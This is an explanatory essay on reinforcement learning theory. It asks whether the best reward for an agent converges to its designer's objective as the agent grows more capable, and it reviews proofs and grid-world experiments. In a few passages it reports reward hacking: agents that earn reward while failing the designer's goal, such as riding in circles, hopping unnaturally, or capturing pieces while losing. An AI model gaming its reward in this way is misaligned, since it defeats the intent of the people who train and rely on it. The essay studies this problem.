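# Whether optimal agent rewards converge to the designer's objective as agents grow more capable

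## What separates a designer's objective from an agent's reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. The agent's designer has a goal, such as winning a game, and in standard practice uses that goal as the reward. Between 2009 and 2011, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg showed that a limited agent sometimes serves its designer's goal better when the designer rewards it for something else, such as exploring. Sorg also argued that using a different reward has no benefit when the agent has no limits, and inferred that the possible benefit shrinks as agents improve. If he is right, the best reward should converge, in some sense, to the designer's goal as agents grow more capable. This matters to anyone who trains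 strong systems on rewards, which now includes the companies that build language models.

### The learning loop

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, defines the basic terms. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. The environment is everything outside the agent that responds to its actions. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each available action in each state. It learns by changing this policy based on experience.

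The agent's target is not the next reward but the return, a sum over the rewards still to come:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value at γ = 0.99 and almost nothing at γ = 0.9.

An agent's planning depth and lifetime will also matter a good deal. Some agents plan by using a model of the environment to work out where sequences of actions would lead, and their planning depth is the number of steps they look ahead. An agent that looks three steps ahead cannot see food eight steps away. An agent's lifetime is the number of steps it has to learn and act, so the more steps it uses for learning, the fewer it has left to use what it has learned.

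### One number with two jobs

In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) points out that in the standard setup, the designer uses a reward function to judge how well the agent has behaved, and the agent's learning algorithm uses the same function to decide how to behave next. Sorg proposes using a separate function for each purpose. The designer's objective is used to judge behaviour, and the agent reward is what the agent tries to maximise. The designer may choose the agent reward freely, much as one chooses a learning rate.

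Sorg gives the example of a designer who wants a chess agent to win as often as possible. The designer could reward the agent only for winning and punish it only for losing, but this feedback is sparse because a game has many moves and only one result. The agent has to plan all the way to the end of the game to find any feedback, and it has to learn which moves deserved the credit. It might help to also reward the agent for capturing the opposing queen, even though that is not part of the designer's objective.

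Sutton and Barto's textbook uses the same game to give the opposite advice. A chess agent should be rewarded only for winning, because an agent rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them and still lose the game. On this view, the designer should use the reward to communicate what they want and put hints about how to achieve it elsewhere, such as in the agent's starting policy.

Neither recommendation can be right for every agent. A beginner that plays badly may need the queen bonus to learn anything at all. The textbook's warning is about an agent good enough to discover that it can capture pieces without winning. Much also depends on the size of the bonus.

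Separate research examines whether a goal can be expressed as a reward at all. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves that it can exactly when the preferences behind it meet five conditions. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility. The fifth, which concerns time, is that adding the same experience to the start of two possible histories may change the preference between them only by scaling its strength, by a discount that depends on that experience. The paper extends the result to a designer whose preferences are separate from the agent. The result leaves open whether a limited agent does best when given that reward, a question that Sorg's split makes it possible to ask.

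### The optimal reward formula

Sorg's answer takes the form of an optimisation problem:

R* = argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[ U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]

M is the environment, and G(R) is the agent G with R installed as its reward. Running G(R) in M produces a history h, the full record of what the agent observed and did. U(h) is the objective return, the designer's score for that history. E is the average over chance, and 𝓡 is the set of rewards the designer is willing to consider. The optimal agent reward is the one in 𝓡 that leads this agent, acting in this environment, to the highest expected score on the designer's own objective.

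The designer searches for a reward function R, and for each candidate R, the agent searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. The designer scores each R by how well things turn out when this agent pursues it, regardless of how much reward the agent collects.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced the idea in an evolutionary setting, with evolution as the designer and "fitness" as its objective. In one simulation, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 different rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and every reward that beat the best purely food-based one also penalised thirst. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, with rewards ranging from −1 to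 1, and only a narrow range around that value gave any advantage. The thirst penalty helped because the agent had a finite life; given unlimited time, the learning algorithm would in principle have found the best policy with the food-based reward too.

If the objective is among the candidates in 𝓡, the formula guarantees that the optimal agent reward does at least as well as the objective, because the optimum is the best member of that set. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same conclusion from their version, which averages over many environments. The guarantee doesn't specify the size of any improvement, and it covers only the true optimum, whereas designers in practice settle for the best reward from a rough search. It also holds for one agent in one environment, so it doesn't ensure that a reward chosen for one agent will suit a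 more capable agent.

Even an agent that receives the objective as its reward may pursue something slightly different from what the designer measures. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, the agent uses a fixed discount factor of 0.99, while fitness is the total amount of food eaten, with no discount.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) is a benchmark for systems in which language models write reward functions and revise them after seeing the results. It restates the formula with a robot hand as the example. The agent reward might combine the gripper's distance from an object, its contact with the object and the object's height, while the designer judges that reward by how reliably the trained robot picks things up.

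### Bounded and unbounded agents

A bounded agent cannot maximise its expected reward because of limits in its planning, memory, model of the world, learning algorithm or lifetime. Every agent built so far is bounded. Sorg treats the bound as a restriction on the designer, who can choose only from the agents that a fixed machine can run.

The unbounded agent is the best of all possible mappings from histories to actions, with no limit on computation. This is a much stronger condition than being very capable, since a chess program that beats every human may still be far from the best possible mapping. The theorem that no other reward can beat the designer's objective applies only to the unbounded agent, so claims about agents that are merely strong need other support.

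The difference that a better reward makes to a given agent is the gain from reward design:

gain = (objective return with R*) − (objective return with the objective as reward)

Both terms are expected values for the same agent in the same environment. If the designer's objective is among the candidate rewards, the gain cannot be negative.

### Auxiliary rewards and proxy rewards

All of this assumes that the designer can state the objective. Sorg states this assumption explicitly and sets aside the case where it fails. In his example, the designer of a self-driving car punishes crashes and rewards arrival, then finds the car driving on the shoulder because nobody had thought to forbid it.

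An auxiliary reward is a term that the designer deliberately adds to a known objective, such as the queen bonus or an exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states or trying unfamiliar actions. A proxy reward stands in for an objective that the designer cannot state or measure exactly. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat this as the normal case for AI systems because they consider human preferences too complex to codify. Their examples include a coding agent rewarded for the number of unit tests its program passes, and a reward function that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of outcomes.

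A designer can remove an auxiliary reward that misfires and fall back on the objective, but has no such fallback when the objective itself is a proxy. The guarantee also fails, because the true objective is not among the candidate rewards, and the designer cannot even score the candidates properly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a case in which the benchmark's own reward, used to judge behaviour, was a proxy. In a simulated humanoid's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of that reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written scripts scored comparably by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot.

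Reward hacking is gaining reward in ways that fail the designer's objective. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which agents satisfied the task as defined but not as intended, and advises developers to distrust a new objective even after extensive testing. An auxiliary reward can also lead to reward hacking, so reward hacking alone does not show which kind of reward is at fault.

The theory of optimal rewards is about auxiliary rewards. Much of the evidence from language models is about proxies, so it bears on the theory only indirectly. In practice, one reward formula often combines the two. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training rewards that combine a score for the answer with a term for correct formatting and a penalty for repetition. The formatting term and the repetition penalty are plausibly auxiliary. The answer score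 may be very nearly the objective when the task is a sum with one right answer, but it is almost certainly a proxy when the task is a long report.

### Three meanings of "converge"

The statement that optimal rewards converge to the objective could mean that the gain from reward design goes to zero. In that case, a strong enough agent performs about as well with the plain objective as its reward as it does with the best possible reward. This claim about performance is the closest to Sorg's inference.

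Convergence could also mean that the optimal agent reward itself comes to match the designer's objective. If the two are the same function, the gain from using the reward instead of the objective is zero by definition, but the gain can also be zero when they differ. A perfect chess player plays equally well whether it gets 10 or 1 for a win, and it plays just as well under many rewards that look nothing like the objective.

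The best reward for a limited agent can differ drastically from the designer's objective. Sorg tested a learning agent on a grid where it could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm across the grid and use it to catch a fish, worth 1. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured worms and heavily penalised fish, reversing the designer's ranking, because the agent would have had too little time to benefit from fishing once it had learned how. From 26,000 steps, the best reward ranked fish above worms, as the designer did, but it still differed from the objective because it heavily penalised eating worms, to which the designer gave a small positive value.

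The remaining meaning is that a fixed bonus helps an agent while it is weak but harms it once it is strong. Sorg recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. Because there was no matching penalty for travelling in the wrong direction, the agent rode in circles. The experiment shows that a well-meant bonus can go wrong, but it does not show that greater skill was the cause.

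Suppose a chess agent gets a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.1 for each queen it captures. A strong agent may see one line of play that wins for certain and captures one queen, for a reward of 1.1, and another that lets the opponent promote pawns, captures three queens and wins 85% of the time, for an average reward of 1.15. It will choose the second and win less often. A beginner can't see far enough ahead to find the second line, so the bonus doesn't cause this problem and may well help it learn to play. Even for the strong agent, the best reward the designer can choose is never worse than rewarding wins alone, because that option is always available, so the harm comes from keeping the beginner's bonus.

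## Why can no other reward beat the objective for an agent without limits?

Sorg answers this question by comparing four agents. The parameter θ stands for all of an agent's settings other than its reward, such as its learning rate, its planning depth and the design of its learning algorithm. The limited set, Θ, contains the settings that the designer's machine can run. The unlimited set, Θ̄, contains every possible rule for turning a history into an action. Pairing each set with each of two kinds of reward gives four design problems, and each agent in the table is the best solution to one of them.

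| | Best agent in the limited set Θ | Best agent in the unlimited set Θ̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Objective as reward | A | B |
| Best available reward | C | D |

A is the best agent a conventional designer could build. C is the best agent the same designer could build on the same machine by also searching for a better reward.

### Why the two unlimited agents tie

Most of the ranking follows from the same principle as the guarantee for optimal rewards, which is that adding members to a set cannot make its best member worse. Moving right in the table adds agents, and moving down adds rewards, provided the objective is itself among the candidates. So A scores no higher on the objective than B or C, and neither B nor C scores higher than D. The principle does not show whether D scores higher than B.

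D cannot beat B. Let V* be the highest expected score on the objective that any rule for choosing actions can reach. B reaches V* because it is the best such rule. D may pursue some other reward, but it is also a rule for choosing actions, and its reward affects the designer's score only through those actions. So D can at best tie with B. The same is true of C, so a better reward can at most close the gap between A and B for a limited agent. Sorg's main claim is that in many environments it closes part of that gap.

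The argument is close to a tautology. Since Θ̄ contains every rule, one of its members makes the best choices while ignoring its reward, and that agent would reach V* whatever reward it was given. The result becomes interesting only if we also suppose that real agents come to resemble B as they get better at maximising their reward.

B is not omniscient, and it can still lose through bad luck. Sorg treats a designer's uncertainty about the environment as a coin toss at the start that decides which environment the agent is in. An agent following the best rule has to explore to learn the result, and it explores exactly as much as the information is worth to the objective. An exploration bonus could only move it away from that amount.

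Nobody can build B for a problem of any real size. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian distinguish the agent function, an abstract mapping from everything perceived so far to an action, from the agent program that a particular machine runs. B is the best agent function, but there may be no program that implements it, because choosing an action takes computing time. For this reason, they conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. They mention chess programs that would find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

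But in a small enough environment, a modest program can do everything B could. One of Sorg's test environments is a grid where food is never more than eight steps away. A planner that looks eight steps ahead is in effect unbounded there, although it would play chess badly.

### From conjecture to accepted result

The tie was first conjectured in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010), which compared six agents. The two extra agents had settings that the designer had fixed in advance. The paper gives the tied pair as "E and F", but this looks like a slip, because E is a limited agent in its table. The reason given, that unbounded agents can already maximise the objective, fits C and F, the two unbounded agents. Sorg's thesis a year later uses the four-agent table, names the right pair and asserts the tie outright, with the same reason.

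Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) listed as a known result in *Strong Mitigation* that the optimal reward and the objective score equally if the objective is among the candidate rewards and the agent is unlimited in capability with respect to its environment. Guo, Singh and Lewis worded this more carefully in *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*, writing that for an unbounded agent the objective is always "an optimal internal reward function", since other rewards may be just as good.

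The 2010 paper and the thesis both conclude from the tie that reward design has less room to help as the set of available agents expands towards Θ̄. The tie alone doesn't establish this, because it applies only to unbounded agents.

### A bound for agents that exist

A slightly different argument does reach limited agents. Take any agent, and let J(R) be its expected score on the designer's objective when its reward is R. Suppose that with the objective as its reward it comes within ε of the best achievable score:

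J(objective) ≥ V* − ε

No agent can score more than V*, so for every other reward R:

J(R) − J(objective) ≤ V* − J(objective) ≤ ε

The gain from reward design is therefore at most ε. Suppose a chess agent rewarded only for winning wins 97% of its games against some opponent. No agent can win more than 100%, so another reward can add at most 3 percentage points. The designer can use the bound without knowing V*, since any upper limit on V* will do.

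The bound also suggests when to stop looking for a better reward. Bratman and colleagues distinguish weak mitigation, where a better reward exists, from strong mitigation, where the designer still benefits even though the search for that reward uses part of the same computing budget. Once ε is smaller than the gain from using that computing elsewhere, the search is not worth running, even if a slightly better reward exists.

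If agents' scores with the plain objective approach V*, then ε goes to zero, and so does the gain. In that sense Sorg's inference is correct. But the condition is about the agent's score on this objective, in this environment, over its whole lifetime, and an agent can be capable in other ways and still score far below V*.

In an experiment by Sorg and colleagues, an agent searches for worms in three dead-end corridors. Each time it eats one, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the agent can see the worm only when standing on it. The agent plans to practically unlimited depth, but it treats its current view as a complete description of the world, so it cannot keep track of which corridors it has checked. With the objective as its reward, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two in 200,000 steps, while an agent moving at random ate 0.006 per step.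 A reward that mainly favored actions the agent had not tried recently raised its rate to 0.0745. An agent that could remember where it had looked, which the researchers treat as unbounded, ate 0.1153 per step. The gap ε between this agent and the one given the objective was therefore about 0.115, even with almost no limit on planning, and the better reward closed roughly two thirds of it.

Slow learning has a similar effect, as in the thirst experiment. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent's lifetime total usually depends more on how efficiently it learns than on the policy it would eventually reach. For some objectives, such as a company's profit, nobody knows a useful upper limit, so the designer cannot tell how large ε is.

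The gain can grow even as ε shrinks. Suppose one agent falls 30 points short of V* and the best reward adds 1 point, while a better agent falls 10 points short and the best reward adds 9. Both cases satisfy the bound.

### Many rewards can be equally good

The bound is about scores. It shows that a strong enough agent has little to gain from another reward, but not that the best reward comes to resemble the objective. Sorg supplies an extreme counterexample. Take any policy π that names one action for each state s, and define a reward that depends only on whether the agent's action a is the one that π prescribes:

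R(s, a) = 0 if a = π(s), and −1 otherwise

An agent avoids every penalty only by following π, so π is the only optimal policy for this reward in any environment. If π is also the best policy for the designer's objective, an unbounded agent does just as well with this reward as with the objective. For chess, the reward would be 0 for the best move in each position and −1 for any other move, with no separate reward for winning.

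A designer who could write down this reward would already know the best move in every position and wouldn't need an agent to find it. Sorg contrasts it with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. The designer can write that reward without knowing how to reach the goal, but the agent then has to work out the route, and any limits on its planning or learning affect how well it does. Most rewards lie between these extremes. Sorg argues that the less limited the agent is, the better it copes with rewards close to the goal-only one.

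This suggests that the objective joins the set of best rewards once the agent is good enough, and the other rewards can remain in it. The best reward therefore need not move towards the objective as agents improve. Potential-based shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged, so it produces any number of other rewards that tie with the objective.

The same example shows that the ε bound can be exact. A planner that looks only one step ahead will follow π from its first move, because the penalty for deviating is immediate. With this reward, a very weak agent reaches V* and gains the full ε. Sorg notes that although a designer can move all the computation from the agent into the reward, the reward normally runs on the same machine. So how much a weak agent gains depends heavily on which rewards its designer can write down and has enough computing power to run.

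The tie also doesn't show that a bonus meant for a beginner will harm a strong agent, because it only sets an upper limit on how well other rewards can do.

### An evolutionary model in which the objective does strictly better

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) made a stronger claim about evolution in *Information, evolution and utility*, five years before Sorg's thesis. They ask why people want food and sex for their own sake if descendants are all that counts. They argue that for an agent who fully understands the causal and statistical structure of the world, wanting only descendants does "strictly better" than also caring about intermediate actions such as eating. Sorg, who cites the paper as an influence, shows only that the objective does no worse than any other reward. The results differ because Sorg and the two economists let a reward depend on different things.

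In the model, an agent makes a single decision, whether to accept or reject an option such as a chance to eat. It succeeds, meaning it survives long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Both probabilities vary between occasions, and the agent sees only a noisy signal of each. It turns each signal into an estimate using the same fixed rule, φ.

That shared rule is the agent's limitation, since the two signals may not be equally reliable. Samuelson and Swinkels defend this assumption by arguing that selection can adjust an appetite far more easily than it can add knowledge. A small mutation can make an animal a little keener on sex, but it would take far more to make the animal aware that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time.

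The agent gets a utility of 1 for success, 0 for failure and y for the act of accepting. If δ is its estimate of p minus its estimate of q, it accepts whenever

y + δ > 0

Selection favours whichever y produces the most successes. With y = 0 the agent cares only about the outcome, which is the equivalent of using the objective as its reward. Assuming that a higher estimate never goes with a lower true advantage on average, Samuelson and Swinkels prove that y = 0 is best if and only if

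E[p − q | δ = 0] = 0

In words, when the agent judges the two options equal, they must be equal on average. Only close calls matter, because a small change in y affects no other decision. In one example, the agent's estimates of both options are correct on average, but selection still favours a negative y because the agent overrates accepting when it is undecided.

In another of their examples, p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal of q is noise, spread evenly from 0 to 1, which the agent treats as the true value. When this agent is undecided, accepting is better by 1/6 on average, so it rejects too often. The best correction is y = 1/3. The first row below gives this agent's success rates, averaged over all occasions, and the second row gives those of an agent that knows q is 1/3.

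| | Utility for success only | Extra utility of 1/3 for accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a useless signal of q | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Agent that knows q | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The appetite that helps the confused agent lowers the informed agent's chance of success by 5.6 percentage points. With y = 1/3, the informed agent accepts even when p is close to zero, because the reward for eating outweighs the lost chance of success. The objective is "strictly better" for this agent because a fixed reward for eating makes it eat whenever eating is the worse choice by less than that reward, and it would otherwise have made all of those decisions correctly.

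The objective would lose its strict advantage if p and q never changed. Samuelson and Swinkels call that case trivial, since selection could reward the right action or penalise the wrong one. That would be a small example of Sorg's policy-specific reward, and it would tie with the objective. There would also be a tie if the utility of eating could vary with p and be positive only when eating was the right choice, but then selection would have to build in the correct answer for every circumstance. So the two claims are compatible. No reward can beat the objective for an agent that understands its world perfectly, and a reward does strictly worse if it has to serve many circumstances that its designer couldn't foresee and gets some of them wrong.

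The model also supports a near-converse of Sorg's result, that imperfect agents should nearly always gain something from an added utility, though perhaps very little. For an agent that misreads its signals, y = 0 is best only if its errors happen to cancel exactly at the point of indecision, and Samuelson and Swinkels show that almost any change in circumstances would stop them from cancelling. Sorg supports the near-converse with experiments but does not prove it. The proof here covers a single yes-or-no decision with no planning or learning, so it is better evidence that the reasoning is sound than of how large the effect would be in any real agent.

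In some cases, an added utility can make up for everything the agent lacks. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, the abstract of a seminar talk at Simon Fraser University, describes a case where the information is split between evolutionary history and the individual. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good, and the individual knows where the food is. If the utility function contains the first fact and the individual acts on the second, the choice can be optimal even though the individual doesn't know why food matters.

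### What the result assumes

Sorg assumes that the designer knows the objective and can compute it from what the agent has observed and done. He makes the second assumption for convenience, and allows that a designer may care about things the agent never observes. Even then, no agent could exceed V*, but a reward computed from the agent's history could not depend on anything the history leaves out. The designer would have to use the objective's expected value given that history as the reward, and would need to know how to calculate it.

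The agent must also maximise the same total that the designer scores. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 2 ten steps later, which it values at about 0.7. A designer who adds up rewards without discounting prefers the 2. If the objective is its reward, this agent will make the wrong choice however well it plans, and a different reward could correct it.

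The argument also assumes that the agent pursues its reward. If training leaves a system pursuing something else, its skill is no reason to expect a score near V*. The ε bound still holds, because it depends only on how well the agent scores.

Finally, the environment must respond only to the agent's actions. The proof that B and D tie assumes this, since it treats the reward as affecting the score only through actions. If other people or agents can find out what an agent wants and treat it accordingly, two agents that would act identically may be treated differently, and V* is no longer an upper limit on what a change of reward can achieve. Samuelson and Swinkels exclude such effects by assuming that how well a utility function does never depends on which other utility functions are common in the population. Sorg avoided them in experiments with Othello by keeping the opponent fixed, and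 left rewards for several interacting agents to future work.

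## Does the gain from a different reward shrink steadily as the agent improves?

The gain usually does not shrink steadily. Several experiments relax one of an agent's limits in stages and search for the best reward at each stage. In most, the gain rises before it falls, and in some it remains at the last stage. Relaxing one limit can increase the gain when another stays in place.

### Looking further ahead

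Sorg and colleagues ran the cleanest test, using the world of three dead-end corridors but letting the agent see the worm wherever it was. The world is a three-by-three grid, and each worm eaten is worth 1 to the designer. The agent learns a model of the environment from experience and uses it to work out the best moves up to a fixed number of steps ahead, from 0 to 9. At depth 0 it moves at random, and at depth 8 it can plan a route to the worm from anywhere.

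An agent with a depth of 3 that stands six steps from the worm finds no reward along any path. All its options look equal, so it picks one at random, which is a slow way to find food. To give it some direction, the researchers considered rewards of this form:

R = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. If β₂ is positive, the agent gets more reward for actions it hasn't taken recently, so it moves through the corridors instead of staying in one. Setting β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 0 gives the designer's objective. For each depth, the researchers searched for the best pair of weights using runs of 10,000 steps. They then compared the resulting reward with the objective over 200,000 steps, averaging 200 trials.

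The designed reward gave no gain at planning depth 0 or from depth 8 onward. In between, it helped a great deal. At some depths, the agent did at least as well as one that planned two steps further ahead using the designer's objective. With five actions available, a planner that checked every sequence would have 25 times as many to check if it looked two steps further ahead.

In his thesis, Sorg plots the gain against planning depth and finds that it rises and then falls. He expects the same pattern for other kinds of limits, with little gain for an agent that is nearly unbounded or so limited that it acts almost at random.

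### Why the gain rises first

The gain first grows and then shrinks as the agent plans more deeply. It depends on how far the agent falls short when its reward is the designer's objective, and on how much of that shortfall a different reward can recover. At depth 0 the shortfall is largest, but the agent ignores its reward, so no reward can help it. Deeper planning makes the agent better at exploiting a helpful reward, but it also reduces the shortfall. The first effect outweighs the second only at shallow depths.

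On this account, the rising part of the curve should disappear if the designer can write a reward that even the weakest agent can use. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, reports results consistent with this. The corridors were nearly the same, but one move in ten did not go as intended, and the depth-0 agent acted on its immediate reward instead of moving at random. An algorithm adjusted the reward during the agent's life, starting from the designer's objective.

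In one version, the reward had a separate adjustable number for every combination of observation and action. Agents with this reward approached the best possible score at every planning depth, including 0, so the gain equaled the shortfall of agents with the plain objective. Those agents did better the deeper they planned, so the gain was largest for the weakest agent and shrank steadily until it vanished at depth 6, which was deep enough to reach any worm in this version.

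In the other version, the reward had only four adjustable terms, two of them based on how recently the agent had visited a place or tried an action there. Agents with depths below 3 now fell short of the best possible score, and the depth-0 agent did badly. Agents with depths from 3 to 5 reached the best score, and did so faster than with the full table of numbers. So the hump arises partly because the available rewards are crude. As the researchers point out, a full table would not be feasible in a large problem, which suggests that humps are the normal case.

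*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) reports a similar rise in tasks where the agent has to gather evidence before committing. It compares a planner that maximises reward alone with one that also values information, at different discount factors. At 0.9, both planners were so short-sighted that they behaved identically on two of the tasks, making about six observations on Diagnosis and about two on Bandit. At 0.99, the planner that values information had a success rate 7 percentage points higher on Diagnosis and 22 points higher on Bandit. Valuing information only helps a planner that looks far enough ahead to benefit from several observations in a row.

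With no discounting, the pattern was the same as at 0.99, so on this task the gain rose and then stayed high. The reward-only planner presumably had some other limit that a longer horizon did not remove, because an unbounded planner could not have gained from a different reward. On a third task, Tiger, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time at every discount factor, so the gain could be at most one percentage point, as the ε bound requires.

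### Good planning with a bad model

In the corridor experiment with a visible worm, planning depth was the only limit that mattered, so an agent with unlimited depth had nothing to gain from a different reward. When the worm is hidden, as in the version described earlier, the same kind of planner eats far less than an agent that moves at random if its reward is the designer's objective. The random agent eventually wanders elsewhere, but Sorg explains that the planner tends to get stuck exploring the same place because its model doesn't record that it has just looked there.

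The best reward in that experiment gave nearly seven times as much weight to the recency term as to eating. Sorg thinks the weight had to be this large because the term had to both encourage exploration and outweigh the model's false predictions that food was nearby.

In their later paper, Sorg and colleagues found that planning could be harmful at modest depths too. When the worm was hidden and the reward was the designer's objective, agents that planned one, two or six steps ahead ate less than an agent that didn't plan. Adjusting the reward helped the agent without planning only a little and helped the planners much more. In this world, the gain was larger for agents that were better at planning, because they started from a lower score and could make more use of a good reward.

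The same research group built two more worlds around specific flaws in the agent's model. In the Dark Room, worms appear alternately in the top-right and bottom-right corners, and the short route between them passes through a dark room of two squares, where the agent's location sensor gives the same reading on both. From experience, the agent expects that it will sometimes come out on the far side after entering the room, but it does not relate the side where it exits to the side where it entered. With the objective as its reward, it keeps entering the room and leaving on the side it came from.

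In the Windy world, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, and moves in front of the fan fail 95% of the time. In the agent's model, its next location does not depend on where the worm is, so the model cannot represent the wind correctly. The agent tries to push through, although walking around would be quicker.

The researchers let the reward include a penalty for visiting places where the agent's predictions had recently been wrong and a bonus for actions it had rarely tried. They allowed the bonus because a new agent's model is bad everywhere, and a penalty alone might stop it from learning a good one. The best rewards for both worlds combined a heavy penalty for prediction errors, a moderate reward for eating and a small bonus for rare actions. Every planning agent in the table plans to practically unlimited depth, and the scores are worms eaten per step.

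| World | Moving at random | Objective as reward | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, worm hidden | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark Room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Windy | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The comparison agent in the corridors remembers where it has looked. In the other two worlds, the comparison agent is the best one that avoids the troublesome squares, so an unbounded agent might score higher. The designed reward closed about 99% of the gap to that comparison agent in the Dark Room and 96% in the Windy world.

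The researchers also tested each reward in the other world. The best Windy reward scored 0.0896 in the Dark Room, and the best Dark Room reward scored 0.0782 in the Windy world. Each did almost as well as the reward found for that world, or slightly better. Both rewards compensate for the same weakness, which is that the agent's model misses certain dependencies. If that is why they transfer, the gain would remain until someone fixed the model, even if the agent improved in other ways.

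*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a related mismatch between accuracy and performance in neural networks. It compares three versions of a learned world model, a network that predicts what an agent's actions will lead to. Their single-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. Over short horizons, the more accurate models also produced better plans. Over a longer horizon, plans from the two most accurate models did worse than random actions because the plans overshot the target.

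The paper suggests that an accurate model makes some actions look much better than others, so the planner chooses nearly the largest moves it can make. The planner's objective counts only the final position, so it doesn't penalise overshooting before the horizon ends. If this is right, a penalty along the way might help the accurate models most. But the result could also be due to the amount of history each model received, and three models are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

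### Finer distinctions

Sorg and colleagues also used a standard problem, the Acrobot, to test a learner that does no planning. The Acrobot is a two-link arm that hangs from a fixed shoulder and has a motor only at the elbow. The agent has to swing the tip above a line one arm's length higher than the shoulder, and the designer counts the steps it takes to do this 50 times. The agent tracks two angles and two speeds and divides the range of each into k bins. With more bins it can make finer distinctions, but what it learns in one position carries over to fewer others.

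The objective gives −1 for every step. The researchers also considered rewards that depended on the height of the tip. With two bins, these rewards didn't help because the agent's representation of the arm was too coarse to use information about height. A height reward did help with every larger number of bins they tried, up to about 12. At many of these settings, the designer could gain more by changing the reward than by changing the number of bins.

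The gain appeared once the agent was good enough to use the reward, and it did not disappear within the range tested. The best reward stayed roughly the same throughout, at −0.1 plus the height of the tip, and showed no sign of moving towards the objective. The number of bins is an imperfect measure of ability, because adding more can slow learning. Even an agent with enough bins to represent an excellent policy has to spend time finding it, and the designer's evaluation includes that time.

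### A longer lifetime

In Sorg's experiment with worms and fish, time limited the agent. Eating worms is easy, because the agent only has to find their corner and stay there. Fishing is harder, because the agent has to avoid eating the worm on the way and go back for another after each catch. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward at every multiple of 1,000.

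The agent's reward depends on whether it has just eaten a fish, a worm or nothing. Sorg also tried to improve the designer's objective by adding the same constant to all three values, which keeps the designer's ranking but changes how the agent explores early in life. For each lifetime, he compared the best reward with the best of these adjusted objectives.

For lifetimes up to 25,000 steps, agents with the best reward did only slightly better than agents with the adjusted objective, since both lived mostly on worms. Agents with the best reward began to fish when lifetimes reached 26,000 steps, but agents with the adjusted objective did not fish until about 40,000, and the gain grew rapidly in between. Beyond 40,000 steps, both fished, and the gain levelled off at about 450 points.

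A rough calculation accounts for most of that figure. Eating worms brings in 0.04 points per step. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps, so to catch up by step 26,000, fishing has to bring in about 0.074 points per step once the agent has learned it. Over the 14,000 steps after it catches up, the difference of 0.034 points per step adds up to about 480 points, close to the gain Sorg measured.

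Whether this gain shrinks depends on whether the designer measures it in total or per step. A total gain of 450 points is 0.011 per step over a lifetime of 40,000 steps and 0.009 over 50,000. If the total stayed constant, the gain per step would approach zero as lifetimes grew, but a designer who cares about the total would still be 450 points better off with the best reward.

The best reward changed abruptly. For lifetimes below 12,000 steps, it gave a little for worms and nothing for fish, because the agent would never learn to catch any. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it had the reversed ranking described earlier, with a heavy penalty for fish. The best reward did come to agree with the designer about fish for long enough lifetimes, but it was further from the objective for a lifetime of 20,000 steps than for one of 10,000.

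The timing of the switch also depended on the agent. Sorg's agent took a random action 10% of the time to explore. When he raised that rate, the switch came at longer lifetimes, because the agent was more likely to eat its bait on the way to the fish.

Extra time helps an agent less if the objective gives no feedback during that time. Singh and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to open boxes to get food. Some agents lived for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. Others lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. In both cases, the best reward beat the best reward based only on food.

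In the longer lifetime, the best reward led agents to open empty boxes, so they already knew how to open them when the food arrived. It also led them to move back and forth between two boxes, which usually produced more food than staying at one. Agents with the food-based reward mostly waited beside a single box for it to close so they could open it again.

### More data

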